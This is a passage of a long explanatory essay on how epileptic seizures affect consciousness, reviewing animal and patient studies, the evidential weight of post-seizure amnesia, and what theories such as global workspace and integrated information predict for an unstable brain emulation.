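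Individual neurons also differed widely from the average. In the cortex, 37% of neurons fired less throughout the seizure, 28% fired more only at its start, 26% showed no obvious change and 9% fired more throughout. The thalamus contained the same four groups, and 47% of its neurons fired less throughout. Firing became more rhythmic in all the groups, so if a single change in the neurons explains why the rats stopped responding, the rhythm of firing is a better candidate than the rate.

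When a region "lights up" on a brain scan during a seizure, its neurons are not necessarily firing faster. In the same strain of rats, the signal from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, fell by about 1% in the touch cortex and rose by about 0.5% in the thalamus, even though the thalamic neurons were firing less.

### A tone that reaches the auditory cortex

An older theory held that the rhythm blocks sensory signals in the thalamus before they reach the cortex. Sumsky, Ashmeade and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral unresponsiveness and impaired auditory event-related potentials in the anterior insula*, tested this with the same kind of tone task. They placed electrodes in the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first reach the cortex, and in the anterior insula, which helps pick out events that matter to the animal. They used ten rats from the epileptic strain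 and ten from its non-epileptic parent strain.

The auditory cortex responded to the tone about as strongly during a seizure as at other times. In healthy rats, the tone also set off an oscillation in the insula that lasted as long as the sound. In the epileptic rats, this oscillation was already weaker between seizures, and it almost disappeared during them. The signal evidently reached the cortex, but at least one later stage of processing failed. Sumsky and colleagues cite a similar finding under anaesthesia, when spoken commands still activate the auditory cortex but no longer activate the anterior insula.

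It is less clear whether the rats stopped hearing the tone. The insula's response also shrank in rats that were full and had stopped licking. Those rats were awake and presumably heard the tone, so a weak response in the insula does not by itself mean that an animal is unaware of a sound. Sumsky and colleagues reply that the oscillation shrank but kept its shape in the full rats, whereas a seizure also destroyed its shape. Even so, the insula may be needed to treat a sound as worth acting on rather than to hear it. The electrodes also summed activity across millimetres of tissue, so it is hard to tell what particular cells were doing.

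The paper gives the same three response rates as the 2023 study, with the same margins of error, but reports different numbers of rats and tones, so the rates should not count as independent confirmation that seizures stop rats from responding. Its new evidence is the recordings from the insula.

### Regions that follow one rhythm

These experiments do not explain how the rhythm takes hold. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* (2025, revised September 2026), Hull, Denomme and colleagues used machine learning to find equations that reproduce the rhythm. All their data came from mice with one faulty copy of *Scn8a*, a gene for a sodium channel. Electrodes recorded from 16 regions of the cortex. The seizures began almost simultaneously in the motor areas and the facial touch areas on both sides of the brain.

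The model tracks oscillations at about 7.5, 15 and 22.5 cycles per second in each of these four regions. The algorithm searched for a small set of equations to predict how the 12 oscillations change from one moment to the next. It learned from 25 seizures in each of five mice, using the period from 0.4 seconds before onset to 0.8 seconds after. Hull and colleagues then used the equations to simulate three seconds of 25 other seizures. The error, averaged over 60 measures of the rhythm, was 0.19. Using one mouse's real seizures to predict another's gave a larger error, 0.24.

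Because the equations are short enough to interpret, Hull and colleagues could remove parts of them to find out what caused the seizures. No oscillation in the model grows by itself. It grows through input from other regions, at a rate that depends on timing:

$$\frac{dA_j}{dt} \propto \cos(\theta_k - \theta_j - \varphi)$$

$A_j$ is the strength of the oscillation in region $j$. The angles $\theta_j$ and $\theta_k$ are the points that region $j$ and an input region $k$ have reached in their cycles, and $\varphi$ is the difference between them at which the input makes the oscillation grow fastest. Input half a cycle away from that point makes it shrink. Only removing the coupling between regions, or weakening it at least sixfold, abolished the seizures.

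Recordings from single neurons supported this account. In the deep layers of the touch cortex, neurons fired less overall during seizures, as they had in the rats. But in one of those layers, bursts of rapid spikes became more than four times as frequent. The posterior nucleus, a part of the thalamus, seems to strengthen the connections between cortical regions. When Hull and colleagues used light to activate this nucleus 15 milliseconds before the motor cortex, neurons in the touch cortex responded strongly. Activating either area alone, both at once, or the two 60 milliseconds apart did not have this effect.

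On this account, absence seizures don't need an over-excitable spot. The brain's regions remain connected, perhaps more strongly than usual, but they all follow one rhythm, which may leave them little capacity to exchange anything else. An emulation could have the same fault even if each region were stable when tested alone. The link to consciousness is an inference, since the model's 60 measures all describe electrical activity. Hull and colleagues base this inference partly on evidence that the same circuit is involved in unconsciousness under anaesthesia.

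### The network inhibition hypothesis

The leading explanation for how focal seizures in the temporal lobe impair consciousness is the network inhibition hypothesis, which holds that the seizure suppresses the brain's arousal systems. Liu, Paszkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Decreased cholinergic neuronal firing in a mouse model of temporal lobe seizures*, trace the hypothesis to recordings from inside patients' brains and scans of their blood flow. During seizures that impaired consciousness, the frontal and parietal cortex often showed slow waves of one to four cycles per second, like those of deep sleep or coma. In animals, the neurons that produce these waves alternate between firing and silence.

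*Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* (Liu, Sieu and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposed chain of events. A seizure in the hippocampus excites the lateral septum, a nearby structure with many inhibitory neurons. These neurons suppress the nucleus basalis, which supplies the cortex with acetylcholine, a transmitter that helps keep it awake. They also inhibit the paratenial nucleus, a part of the thalamus that normally excites the nucleus basalis. The cortex then receives less acetylcholine and falls into slow waves, although the seizure itself has not reached it.

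Earlier experiments in rodents tested parts of this chain. Cutting the fornix, the bundle of fibres that carries the discharge from the hippocampus to the septum, prevented both the slow waves and the change in behaviour. Stimulating the septum without causing a seizure produced both. During seizures, stimulating neurons that release acetylcholine brought back electrical signs of an awake cortex. But much of this work used anaesthetized animals, which already have impaired consciousness and cannot show how a seizure changes their behaviour.

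### Tests in awake mice

The two 2025 studies used awake mice placed on a running wheel with their heads held still. Brief pulses of current started a seizure in the hippocampus. Electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex measured slow waves, and the wheel recorded how fast the mouse ran. Both teams excluded from their main analyses any seizures that spread to the orbitofrontal cortex, because in those cases they could not tell whether the cortex was failing for lack of arousal or having a seizure itself.

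Liu, Paszkowski and colleagues recorded single neurons in two arousal centres of the brainstem, then stained them to find out which were cholinergic (releasing acetylcholine). In ten cholinergic neurons, each from a different mouse, the average rate fell from 11.8 to 6.8 spikes per second during seizures. The average hardly changed in 70 other neurons from the same centres, because some fired more and others less. Slow-wave power in the orbitofrontal cortex nearly doubled.

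Cholinergic neurons also fire less when a healthy mouse slows down, so the seizures might have reduced their firing only by making the mice run less. The team checked this by finding times without a seizure when the same mice had slowed by a similar amount. Firing fell by 2.3 spikes per second at those times, compared with 5.0 during seizures. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but with only ten neurons, the test could easily have missed a real one. Slower running may therefore account for almost half of the drop, and possibly more.

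Liu, Sieu and colleagues examined the earlier steps in the chain. They used proteins that glow when they detect a particular transmitter, or when a neuron becomes active:

| Step | Change during the seizure | Seizures (mice) |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory neurons in the lateral septum | More active | 40 (9) |
| GABA in the nucleus basalis | Rose | 48 (10) |
| GABA in the paratenial nucleus | Rose | 66 (11) |
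| Firing in the paratenial nucleus | Fell by about 8% | 10 (7) |
| Glutamate in the nucleus basalis | Rose briefly, then fell | 42 (7) |

They estimated firing in the paratenial nucleus from the size of the combined signal of many cells, recorded with electrodes. All these changes went in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The paper gives the same GABA values for the nucleus basalis and the paratenial nucleus, although they come from different numbers of seizures and mice, so one set is probably a copying error.

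The septum's inhibitory neurons returned to normal within five seconds of the seizure's end, but GABA stayed high in both of the other structures for about 30 seconds. Liu, Sieu and colleagues conclude that some other source of inhibition must take over. That source may help to explain why people remain confused after a temporal lobe seizure has stopped.

In both studies, the behavioural evidence is weaker than the evidence about neurons. Average running speed fell by about a quarter in one study and a third in the other. Many mice froze, but a frozen mouse might still be experiencing something. Both studies also come from Hal Blumenfeld's laboratory at Yale, which proposed the hypothesis, so confirmation by an independent group would be valuable.

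### Evidence from patients

Juan, Górska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness during Focal Impaired Awareness*, found slow waves in people too. They analysed 179 seizures in 41 patients with electrodes inside their brains. Of these, 129 were focal seizures that impaired awareness without a convulsion, and most began in the temporal lobe. Slow-wave activity did not change in the first half of these seizures, but rose in every measured region in the second half. The proportion of patients who did not know they were having a seizure rose from 73% to 97% over the same period.

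*Cessation of gamma activity in the dorsomedial nucleus* reports recordings from electrodes in one patient's thalamus during 87 focal seizures. When the patient was awake, a part of the thalamus thought to support arousal produced regular bursts of fast activity. The bursts stopped as the seizures spread to the middle cingulate cortex and the patient lost consciousness. A finding from one patient may not hold for others, but like the mouse studies, it places part of the failure deep in the brain.

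But slow waves may have different effects in different places. Gorska, Kozma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Signatures of Unresponsiveness vs Unconsciousness During Epileptic Seizures*, asked patients within half an hour of a seizure what they had experienced. When patients became unresponsive, slow waves increased in the frontal lobe, whether or not the patients later reported having been conscious. When patients reported no experience, slow waves had increased further back, in the temporal and parietal lobes. The study had only 15 reports from seven patients and relied on their memories.

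If the result holds, it weakens the case that the mice in the 2025 experiments were unconscious. Those experiments measured slower running and slow waves in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Both could mean that a mouse had stopped acting but still had experiences.

Temporal lobe seizures may also impair consciousness by making brain signals too repetitive. El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*, measured this in 36 seizures from 16 patients, using permutation entropy. The method takes short runs of successive values from a recording and notes the order of their sizes, such as low-middle-high or high-low-middle. If the $i$-th order occurs with probability $p_i$, the entropy is

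$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Permutation entropy measures a signal's complexity by how much the order of its successive values, from low to high, varies. It is zero if the same order occurs every time and highest if all orders are equally common. El Youssef and colleagues found that altered awareness went with a loss of complexity. This fits the idea that a region can be very active and still pass on little information, because its activity keeps repeating.

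### When the seizure spreads through the cortex

Frontal lobe seizures seem to impair consciousness more directly. Salardini and colleagues compared 65 of them in *Relationship between brain activity and impaired consciousness in frontal lobe seizures* (2025), which the neurologist Hai Chen summarizes. They measured how much the power of the electrical signal increased in the frontal lobe where the seizure began and in the rest of the cortex:

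| Type of frontal seizure | Seizures | Increase in the frontal lobe of onset | Increase elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses preserved | 24 | 41% | 11% |
| Responses impaired | 27 | 53% | 40% |
| Spread to a tonic-clonic seizure | 14 | 609% | 637% |

Where the seizure began, the overall increase in power was similar whether or not patients could respond, although the fastest activity rose more in those who could not. The seizures differed more in how far the activity spread. In those that impaired responses, power increased on both sides of the brain and at many frequencies, not just those of slow waves. *Impaired consciousness in frontal lobe seizures* therefore contrasts these seizures with temporal lobe seizures, which impair consciousness by reducing arousal. It also found that seizures with impaired and preserved consciousness did not differ significantly in length, so longer discharges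 alone do not explain why some patients lost consciousness.

*Consciousness as a useful concept in epilepsy classification* similarly distinguishes seizures by severity. Absence seizures and many focal seizures cause moderately severe problems across the cortex and thalamus, and a person may still respond in simple ways. A generalized tonic-clonic seizure causes severe problems in these areas and usually eliminates all meaningful responses.

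### How soon responses fail in tonic-clonic seizures

The other 50 seizures that Juan and colleagues analysed started in one place and spread until they caused a tonic-clonic convulsion. For some of them, video showed how the patients behaved before and after the stiffening began. The researchers compared this with the two halves of the focal seizures that never became convulsions:

| Failure | Focal seizure, first half | Focal seizure, second half | Before the convulsion | During the convulsion |
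|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response to speech | 68% | 70% | 89% | 100% |
| No response to commands to move | 54% | 74% | 93% | 100% |
| No interaction with the examiner | 45% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

About nine in ten patients had therefore stopped responding before the convulsion started. The period before it averaged about a minute but varied greatly. The percentages cover that whole period, so they do not show exactly when patients stopped responding.

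During the convulsion, very fast activity surged across the whole brain. In the second half of these seizures, this activity was more than three times its normal level in every region. Muscle signals explained only about 1% of the brain recordings, so the convulsing muscles did not produce the surge. Slow waves also increased, and at the back of the brain they increased more than in the focal seizures without a convulsion. If Gorska and colleagues are right about where slow waves matter, this is some evidence that patients in a tonic-clonic seizure are unconscious, not just unable to respond.

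During three other seizures, in two patients, tiny electrodes directly recorded the firing of neurons more than two centimetres from where the seizure began. Before the convulsion, their overall firing rate rose by 52% in one seizure and fell by 43% and 49% in the others. After the convulsion began, the rate was above normal in all three, by 83%, 216% and 235%. If these recordings are typical, patients usually stop responding before firing has risen consistently across the cortex. The surge in firing therefore probably does not start the loss of consciousness, though it may deepen it.

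Juan and colleagues also doubt that synchrony is the explanation. Tonic-clonic seizures recruited 69% of recording sites, compared with 45% for focal seizures, but the sites joined at more widely scattered times. The fast activity did peak synchronously, especially in the amygdala and hippocampus. Juan and colleagues suggest that a structure below the cortex drives it, perhaps an arousal centre in the brainstem or basal forebrain. If so, tonic-clonic seizures may overactivate the kind of system that temporal lobe seizures suppress.

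Imaging also shows that a seizure on both sides of the brain affects some regions differently from others. Scans of blood flow in generalized tonic-clonic seizures link unconsciousness to increased activity in the frontal and parietal association cortex, which combines information from many sources. In absence seizures, activity in the same areas falls. *Conceptualizing Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome as a Secondary Network Epilepsy* describes scans of seven people with a severe epilepsy, taken during tonic seizures, which stiffen the body. Overall, blood flow increased in the sides of the parietal lobes and in the cerebellum, and decreased in the frontal and occipital lobes. In patients who received the blood-flow tracer early, flow increased in the brainstem and in both the frontal and parietal lobes, but decreased in areas for vision, touch and movement. These seizures were not tonic-clonic, and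 blood flow is only an indirect measure of how much neurons fire.

### Staying aware through a convulsion

A few people have remained conscious while both sides of their body convulsed. *Painful generalised clonic and tonic-clonic seizures with retained consciousness* (Bell, Walczak and colleagues, 1997) described two such patients and reviewed three earlier ones. Both new patients could remember their seizures, and pain was a prominent part of what they felt. Bell and colleagues proposed that the discharge had spread through the areas for movement and sensation on both sides of the brain but spared the structures needed for consciousness.

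Having only five cases suggests that people rarely stay conscious while both sides of the body convulse, although patients who were aware but forgot it afterwards would not be counted. Nobody recorded firing rates in these five, but a discharge strong enough to convulse both sides of the body must involve intense activity in the motor cortex. All five remained conscious, and at least two felt pain.

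High firing in an unstable emulation does not guarantee that it is unconscious. Consciousness is often lost because arousal systems have gone quiet or because regions can no longer exchange information, and either can happen while average firing falls. Runaway excitation confined to a few regions might cause neither. To judge whether such an emulation was still conscious, someone would need to know which regions the activity had reached, whether the back of the cortex was producing slow waves, and whether signals still passed from sensory areas to the rest of the cortex. If the emulation lacked a brainstem and basal forebrain, a temporal lobe seizure could not make it unconscious by suppressing them.

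## Why forgetting a seizure does not show that nothing was felt

Doctors often learn what a seizure did to someone's mind by asking the person afterwards. Gorska and colleagues, for instance, relied on such reports to separate conscious seizures from unconscious ones. Many people remember nothing, but they may have felt something and forgotten it. If so, some of the evidence that seizures cause unconsciousness is weaker than it looks.

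### The argument from amnesia

The argument has three premises:

1. The person has no memory of the seizure.
2. Any experience during the seizure would have left a memory.
3. The memory would have lasted until someone asked about it.

This argument does not show that the person experienced nothing, because each of its premises can be false. People sometimes report no memories because nobody has asked the right question. The seven patients who told Greyson and colleagues about leaving their bodies did so only when a questionnaire raised the subject.

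A memory can also form and later disappear. *Classification of transient epileptic amnesia attacks* (Ukai, Ito and Watanabe, 2023) describes a man in his early sixties with transient epileptic amnesia, a form of temporal lobe epilepsy that causes repeated attacks of memory loss. Even between attacks, he could not remember some older events, including his daughter's wedding about 11 years earlier. Losing that memory does not show that he was unconscious at the wedding.

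The weakest premise is that any experience would have left a memory, because a seizure may disable the structures that store memories. The value of amnesia as evidence depends on how likely the person was to forget an experience if there was one. Let $E$ mean that the person had an experience and $N$ that they have no memory of it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(\text{not } E \mid N)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(N \mid \text{not } E)}$$

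Someone who experienced nothing will almost always remember nothing, so $P(N \mid \text{not } E)$ is close to 1. Amnesia therefore multiplies the odds of an experience by roughly $P(N \mid E)$. Suppose the odds start even. If people forget only 5% of such experiences, amnesia cuts the odds to 1 to 20. If the seizure makes them forget 95%, the odds are 19 to 20, almost unchanged.

### A man who pleaded for his life

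In March 2026, Saouda and colleagues published the case of a 27-year-old man who was terrified during his seizures but remembered none of it. Medication had stopped his convulsions but not his other seizures, which typically lasted about two minutes. According to his mother, he felt that he was falling and begged people to hold him tightly so that he would not die.

Doctors recorded four of these seizures during a five-day hospital stay. In each one he shouted for help, said he was about to die and pleaded for someone to hold him. He spoke Urdu or English to his mother but only English to the staff. In the second seizure he was pleading with his mother in Urdu when a nurse came in, and he switched to English to ask the nurse to hold him.

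He also used facts about his family to persuade his mother. In the first seizure he asked her, "Would you like to lose me like you lost your daughter?" He mentioned his sister's death again in the fourth seizure. In the third seizure, his mother refused to hold him because the medical team needed to see him on camera. He became more distressed and called out that he was fighting for his life. He asked a nurse whether he was visibly shaking or red. The nurse saw neither, but he insisted that his whole body was shaking.

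Afterwards he remembered nothing. He was surprised to hear that he had seemed frightened, and astonished when he listened to the recording.

During the seizures he had to notice who was in the room, keep a sentence in mind long enough to answer it, and draw on accurate memories of his sister. His distress grew when his mother refused him. The case is strong evidence that a person can perceive, understand and argue during a seizure and later remember none of it. He probably also felt the terror he expressed, although behaviour alone cannot prove this.

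We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and the recordings leave some doubt about what caused his fear. In three seizures he began speaking before the discharge appeared on the scalp EEG. Twice he said that a seizure was about to start, so some of his early fear may have been an ordinary reaction to feeling one coming. Or the discharge may already have begun deep in the brain, where scalp electrodes often miss it.

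The source of the seizures is also uncertain. The EEG pointed to the right temporal lobe, but he had a cyst beside the left one, and Saouda and colleagues could not rule out that the seizures started on that side. The most likely explanation for his amnesia is that the discharge reached the hippocampus on both sides, but they could not tell whether it had.

### Seizures that remove only memory

Saouda and colleagues compare the blind man's amnesia to that in pure amnestic seizures. Palmini and colleagues defined these in 1992 as seizures whose only outward effect is that the person cannot retain what happens during them (described in Ukai and colleagues). The person can otherwise think normally and respond normally to the people and things around them. The blind man's seizures don't fit this definition because they also caused fear and lip smacking, but his memory loss may have had the same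 cause.

Hearing a question, understanding it and answering it depend mainly on parts of the brain other than the hippocampus. A person can keep a sentence in mind for a few seconds, and recall old facts, without forming a lasting memory of the conversation. If a discharge disrupts the hippocampus on only one side, the other side can often still store memories, but if it disrupts both, the person may continue the conversation without storing any memory of it.

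In *Pure amnestic seizure*, Kawaguchi, Inoue and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence for this in recordings from electrodes inside the brain. They searched the records of 401 patients and found three who had pure amnestic seizures. These patients talked and behaved normally while staff examined them thoroughly during the seizures, but they remembered nothing afterwards. The discharge stayed almost entirely within the inner parts of both temporal lobes, and the amnesia began when fast activity spread to both sides. Two of the patients had surgery on one side only, and their seizures stopped.

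Three in 401 is under 1%, but doctors may overlook many such seizures because the patient seems well. One afternoon, the man who had forgotten his daughter's wedding drove his friends home, drove to a gym, came back and had dinner with his wife. That evening he remembered nothing between arriving home and having dinner, although he had driven well and held meaningful conversations. According to Ukai and colleagues, neither the patient nor anyone else usually notices anything wrong during an attack like this.

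Ukai and colleagues did not record his brain activity during the attack, so its link to a seizure is an inference. Doctors rarely have a chance to record such attacks. *The syndrome of transient epileptic amnesia*, a study of 115 patients, describes attacks that typically last 15 to 30 minutes and often begin on waking. In *Cognitive Assessment Before an Amnesic Seizure in Transient Epileptic Amnesia Syndrome*, Bouyer and de Toffol (2022) describe a patient whose memory for events began to fail an hour and a half before an observable seizure, while other abilities remained intact. A person's memory may therefore fail well before anyone can see that a seizure is under way.

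In other attacks of transient epileptic amnesia, people lose some of their existing memories. They may not recognize their home or know what day it is, and they often realize something is wrong and ask the same questions repeatedly. One man in his late seventies sometimes lost his way near the subway station he had used for decades, and he remembered these episodes clearly afterwards. Losing old memories and failing to store new ones are separate faults, and neither requires a person to stop having experiences.

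### Measuring consciousness after a seizure

In *How to Assess Ictal Consciousness?*, Johanson, Valli and Revonsuo (2011) describe consciousness during seizures using two dimensions. These are level, which is how awake and aware a person is, and content, which is what they experience, such as a smell, a memory or fear. A person can have vivid experiences at a low level, as in a dream. *What Does Epilepsy Tell Us About the Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* treats level as awareness of the environment, and notes that physicians usually mean the loss of this awareness when they say "loss of consciousness". By that definition, a terrified patient who no longer knew where they were could count as having lost consciousness.

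The Ictal Consciousness Inventory is a questionnaire that patients fill in after a seizure. Some questions concern their level of consciousness during the seizure, such as whether they knew where they were, understood what people said and could control their gaze. Others concern the content of the experience. The questionnaire can capture experiences that no observer could see, but only if the patient remembers them and a question covers them. Greyson and colleagues used a different questionnaire because this one has no question about out-of-body experiences.

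Zhao, Gebre and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of patient self-report of cognition, awareness, and consciousness during seizures*, tested what patients' answers actually measure. They asked 39 patients about 86 seizures, usually about 13 hours later, and compared the answers with video. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two sources agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

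| What researchers compared the answers with | "Were you aware of what was going on around you?" | "Did you lose consciousness or black out?" |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to other people | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Ability to speak | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Recall within five minutes | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Recall when questioned later | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Patients' answers about awareness matched their memory better than their behaviour. Someone who says "I wasn't aware" may therefore mean only "I don't remember". The figure for later recall exaggerates the match, because it comes partly from another answer on the same questionnaire. Recall within five minutes is a more independent test, and it still matched patients' answers about awareness better than speech or responsiveness did.

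Zhao and colleagues could ask only about seizures that patients knew they had had. Earlier studies they cite found that patients report fewer than half of their seizures. Patients also report seizures that do not appear on an EEG. In *How accurately do adult patients report their absence seizures?* (Pizarro, O'Sullivan and Walker, 2023), 42 adults reported 759 absence seizures, but only 24% coincided with one on the EEG. Self-reports can therefore both miss seizures and overcount them, and asking more carefully would not recover an experience that the brain never stored.

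### Testing during the seizure

Staff can test a patient during a seizure instead of relying on later memory. *A machine‐learning approach for predicting impaired consciousness in absence epilepsy* describes how staff said the patient's name or tapped them when an abnormal rhythm appeared on the EEG. They might then ask the patient to raise their arms, repeat words, say where they were or name objects from a box. Afterwards they asked which words or objects the patient remembered.

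The Responsiveness in Epilepsy Scale makes such testing more consistent. In *Impaired consciousness in epilepsy investigated by a prospective responsiveness in epilepsy scale* (2012), testers used it with 52 patients. They began with difficult questions and commands, and if the patient failed, they tested basic reactions to sensation. The scale can distinguish someone who cannot hold a conversation from someone who does not react at all, but it cannot detect experience in a person who is paralysed or absorbed in a hallucination.

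The cutoff for counting a patient as responsive also varies, so the same patient could be classed as impaired in one study and responsive in another. Zhao and colleagues counted responsiveness as impaired if the patient gave even one abnormal response. In *Preserved ictal responsiveness in right mesial temporal lobe epilepsy*, doctors assessed movement, orientation, memory for words and understanding of commands, and a patient with any one of these intact counted as responsive.

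A third measure, the Consciousness Seizure Scale, combines several signs into a score from 0 to 9, with higher scores for greater alteration of consciousness. Nani and Cavanna list it alongside the other two scales in *The quantitative measurement of consciousness during epileptic seizures*. It counts amnesia after the seizure as a sign of altered consciousness, so if two patients talked throughout, one who forgot everything would score higher than one who remembered. El Youssef and colleagues used this scale when they linked altered consciousness to a loss of signal complexity, so part of that link could reflect lost memory rather than lost experience.

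In practice, staff often test responsiveness but not recall. *Evaluating Consciousness and Awareness During Focal Seizures* reviewed video of 121 seizures in a monitoring unit. Staff had tested responsiveness in 101 of them but recall in only 38.

### How the 2025 classification treats forgetting

The International League Against Epilepsy's 2017 classification divided focal seizures by awareness, which it defined as the ability to recall the seizure. A person who talked sensibly throughout a seizure but later forgot it therefore had "impaired awareness". The 2025 update replaced awareness with consciousness and added responsiveness to the definition. Beniczky and colleagues explain that "awareness" was hard to translate into several languages. Doctors had also been misapplying "impaired awareness" to patients who did not respond.

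Recall and responsiveness sometimes give different answers. Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025*, advise doctors in that situation to consider whether consciousness was preserved. Their examples include patients who failed one test for a specific reason:

| Patient | During the seizure | Afterwards | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
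| Woman, 18 | Followed commands and repeated words | No recall | Preserved |
| Man, 41 | Ignored speech but followed gestures | Full recall | Preserved |
| Man, 28 | Screamed and kicked, could not answer | Recalled it | Preserved |
| Man, 35 | Swore and fumbled with a blanket, unresponsive | No recall | Impaired |

By this reasoning, the blind man was probably conscious throughout, because he kept answering people. Saouda and colleagues nevertheless call his usual seizures "focal impaired-consciousness seizures" in his medical history. If a doctor knew only that he had forgotten a seizure, it would also count as one with impaired consciousness under the 2025 rule. The label therefore depends partly on whether anyone was there to talk to him.

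The guide justifies counting a single failed test as impairment by citing practical concerns such as driving safety. If a doctor is unsure whether someone can respond during a seizure, it is safer to assume they can't. But when the concern is suffering, it is safer to assume they can still feel.

### When forgetting does go with unconsciousness

Some people who remember nothing probably experienced nothing. Pure amnestic seizures are rare among recorded seizures, and many patients who forget a seizure had also stopped responding. In *Partial Seizures Show Bimodal Distribution of Impaired Consciousness*, Cunningham, Chen and colleagues used the Responsiveness in Epilepsy Scale to test whether focal seizures usually remove particular abilities or lower the level of consciousness as a whole. They found that impairment tended to be either slight or severe, which fits an overall drop in consciousness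 better than the loss of separate abilities.

Absence seizures also suggest a general failure, since a failure of memory alone would not explain why patients stop responding at the same time. Some absence seizures impair responses and others spare them, even in the same patient. *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures* compared 1,032 seizures and found that those that impaired behaviour were more intense across most of the brain. But Beniczky and colleagues note that patients occasionally remember test words from an absence seizure in which they did not respond.

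Gorska and colleagues found that slow waves in the temporal and parietal lobes accompanied patients' reports of no experience. This may mean that activity there is necessary for experience. But the temporal lobe contains the hippocampus, so the slow waves might instead have stopped patients from storing what they experienced.

Fluent behaviour may also be less conscious than it looks. The man who swore in his seizures produced real words, but they were automatic and he did not react to anyone. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues did not count spontaneous speech as a response. The blind man's speech may also have been partly automatic, since his pleas were much the same in every seizure and a bilingual person may choose a language for each listener out of habit. But habit doesn't easily explain why he asked whether he was red, or why he argued with his mother when she refused to hold him.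 His case is therefore much better evidence of experience than the swearing.

### An emulation with logs but no memory

Someone running an emulation could record far more than a neurologist can, perhaps every spike in the network, but this log is a memory only if the emulation can use it as a person uses a memory. An emulation with fixed synapses cannot remember a seizure, and neither can one that the operator restarts from a copy saved before the seizure. In both cases $P(N \mid E)$ is 1, so the amnesia is no evidence that nothing was felt.

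An emulation that could read its own log might describe the seizure accurately without remembering it. Similarly, the blind man learned what he had said by listening to his recording, but he did not recall being afraid.

The operator could use the log to find out why the memory was missing. Suppose the discharge had disrupted the simulated hippocampus on both sides while the areas for hearing and speech kept working together. The emulation would probably have forgotten any experience it had, so its amnesia would be very weak evidence that it felt nothing. There would be a better case that it was unconscious if sensory signals had stopped reaching the rest of the cortex and it had also stopped answering questions and acting with any purpose, but that case would depend on those failures rather than on the amnesia.

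Cries for help from an emulation could also be automatic. An operator could test this, as no doctor can, by restarting the simulation from a saved state with the same random numbers and changing only who was listening or what they said. If the emulation repeated the same words regardless, they might be automatic. If it changed its language or responded to a refusal, as the blind man did, that would be evidence of understanding. But each rerun might cause the same terror again. Testing the emulation during the original seizure would avoid that, but a person or program would have to be ready to ask questions as soon as the instability began.

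## What theories of consciousness predict for a brain in seizure

A complete log of an emulation could show that signals had stopped travelling between its regions. Whether experience also stopped depends on what consciousness requires, and theories differ on that. Researchers developed most of these theories to explain waking life, sleep and anaesthesia, but several also cover seizures.

### Global workspace theory

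The brain has many specialized processors that work in parallel on tasks such as recognizing faces and keeping track of location. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that people become conscious of information when a central system, the workspace, broadcasts it to all these processors. In this theory, only one coalition of processors can send its output to the workspace at any moment (Dehaene, 2026).

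Broadcasting requires distant brain regions to coordinate their activity. Bartolomei and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy*, argue that consciousness is lost when synchrony between these regions is either too low or too high. Their group had found that sudden losses of consciousness in seizures coincided with steep rises in synchrony between distant parts of the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus. They suggest that such strong synchrony makes activity in these regions too similar to represent anything in particular, so the signals still travelling between them no longer distinguish, for example, a face from a voice.

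*Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures* found that seizures that impaired responses were more intense across most of the brain from the outset than those that did not, which fits the idea that a brain-wide system has failed. But Juan and colleagues doubt that synchrony explains the loss of consciousness in tonic-clonic seizures, and in temporal lobe seizures the cortex may instead have too little arousal. Workspace theory can accommodate all these causes of failure, but it is harder to test if almost any disturbance could make a workspace fail.

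Global workspace theory defines the workspace by what it does, so a simulated one could in principle support consciousness. A simulated seizure would then end experience if it stopped the workspace from broadcasting. An operator could test whether broadcasting had stopped by feeding the emulation two different sounds and checking whether its regions for memory, speech and planning responded differently to each. But if the workspace were still working, it could broadcast fear caused by a seizure discharge, and the emulation would be conscious of that fear.

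### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from the nature of experience and works back to the brain. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that every experience is specific, because it differs from a vast number of others, and unified, because it does not divide into independent parts. They infer that a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain its past and future states more together than they would separately. Integrated information, written Φ, measures this. A complex is a group of elements with a higher Φ than any overlapping group, and in IIT only complexes have experiences.

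A small example shows how synchrony reduces the number of states that a system can distinguish. Suppose that each of two neurons fires half the time. If they vary independently, the pair has four equally likely states, and its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

If two neurons always fire together, they have only two possible states, both firing or both silent, and their entropy is 1 bit. Locking a thousand independent neurons together would reduce their entropy from 1,000 bits to 1.

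Entropy measures the variety of a system's states, not its integrated information (Φ). *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008), which presents an early version of the theory, illustrates the difference with a digital camera. A sensor with a million light detectors has a huge number of possible states, but its integrated information is zero because the detectors do not affect one another. The two independent neurons also score zero, despite their 2 bits of variety. Two neurons that each copy the other's last output have 2 bits of integrated information under the 2008 definition. This is true even if both happen to fire at every step, because each would have stayed silent if the other had been silent one step earlier.

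Variety still matters if it means the range of states a system could enter. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, show that a system with high Φ on average across its states must have many different states available.

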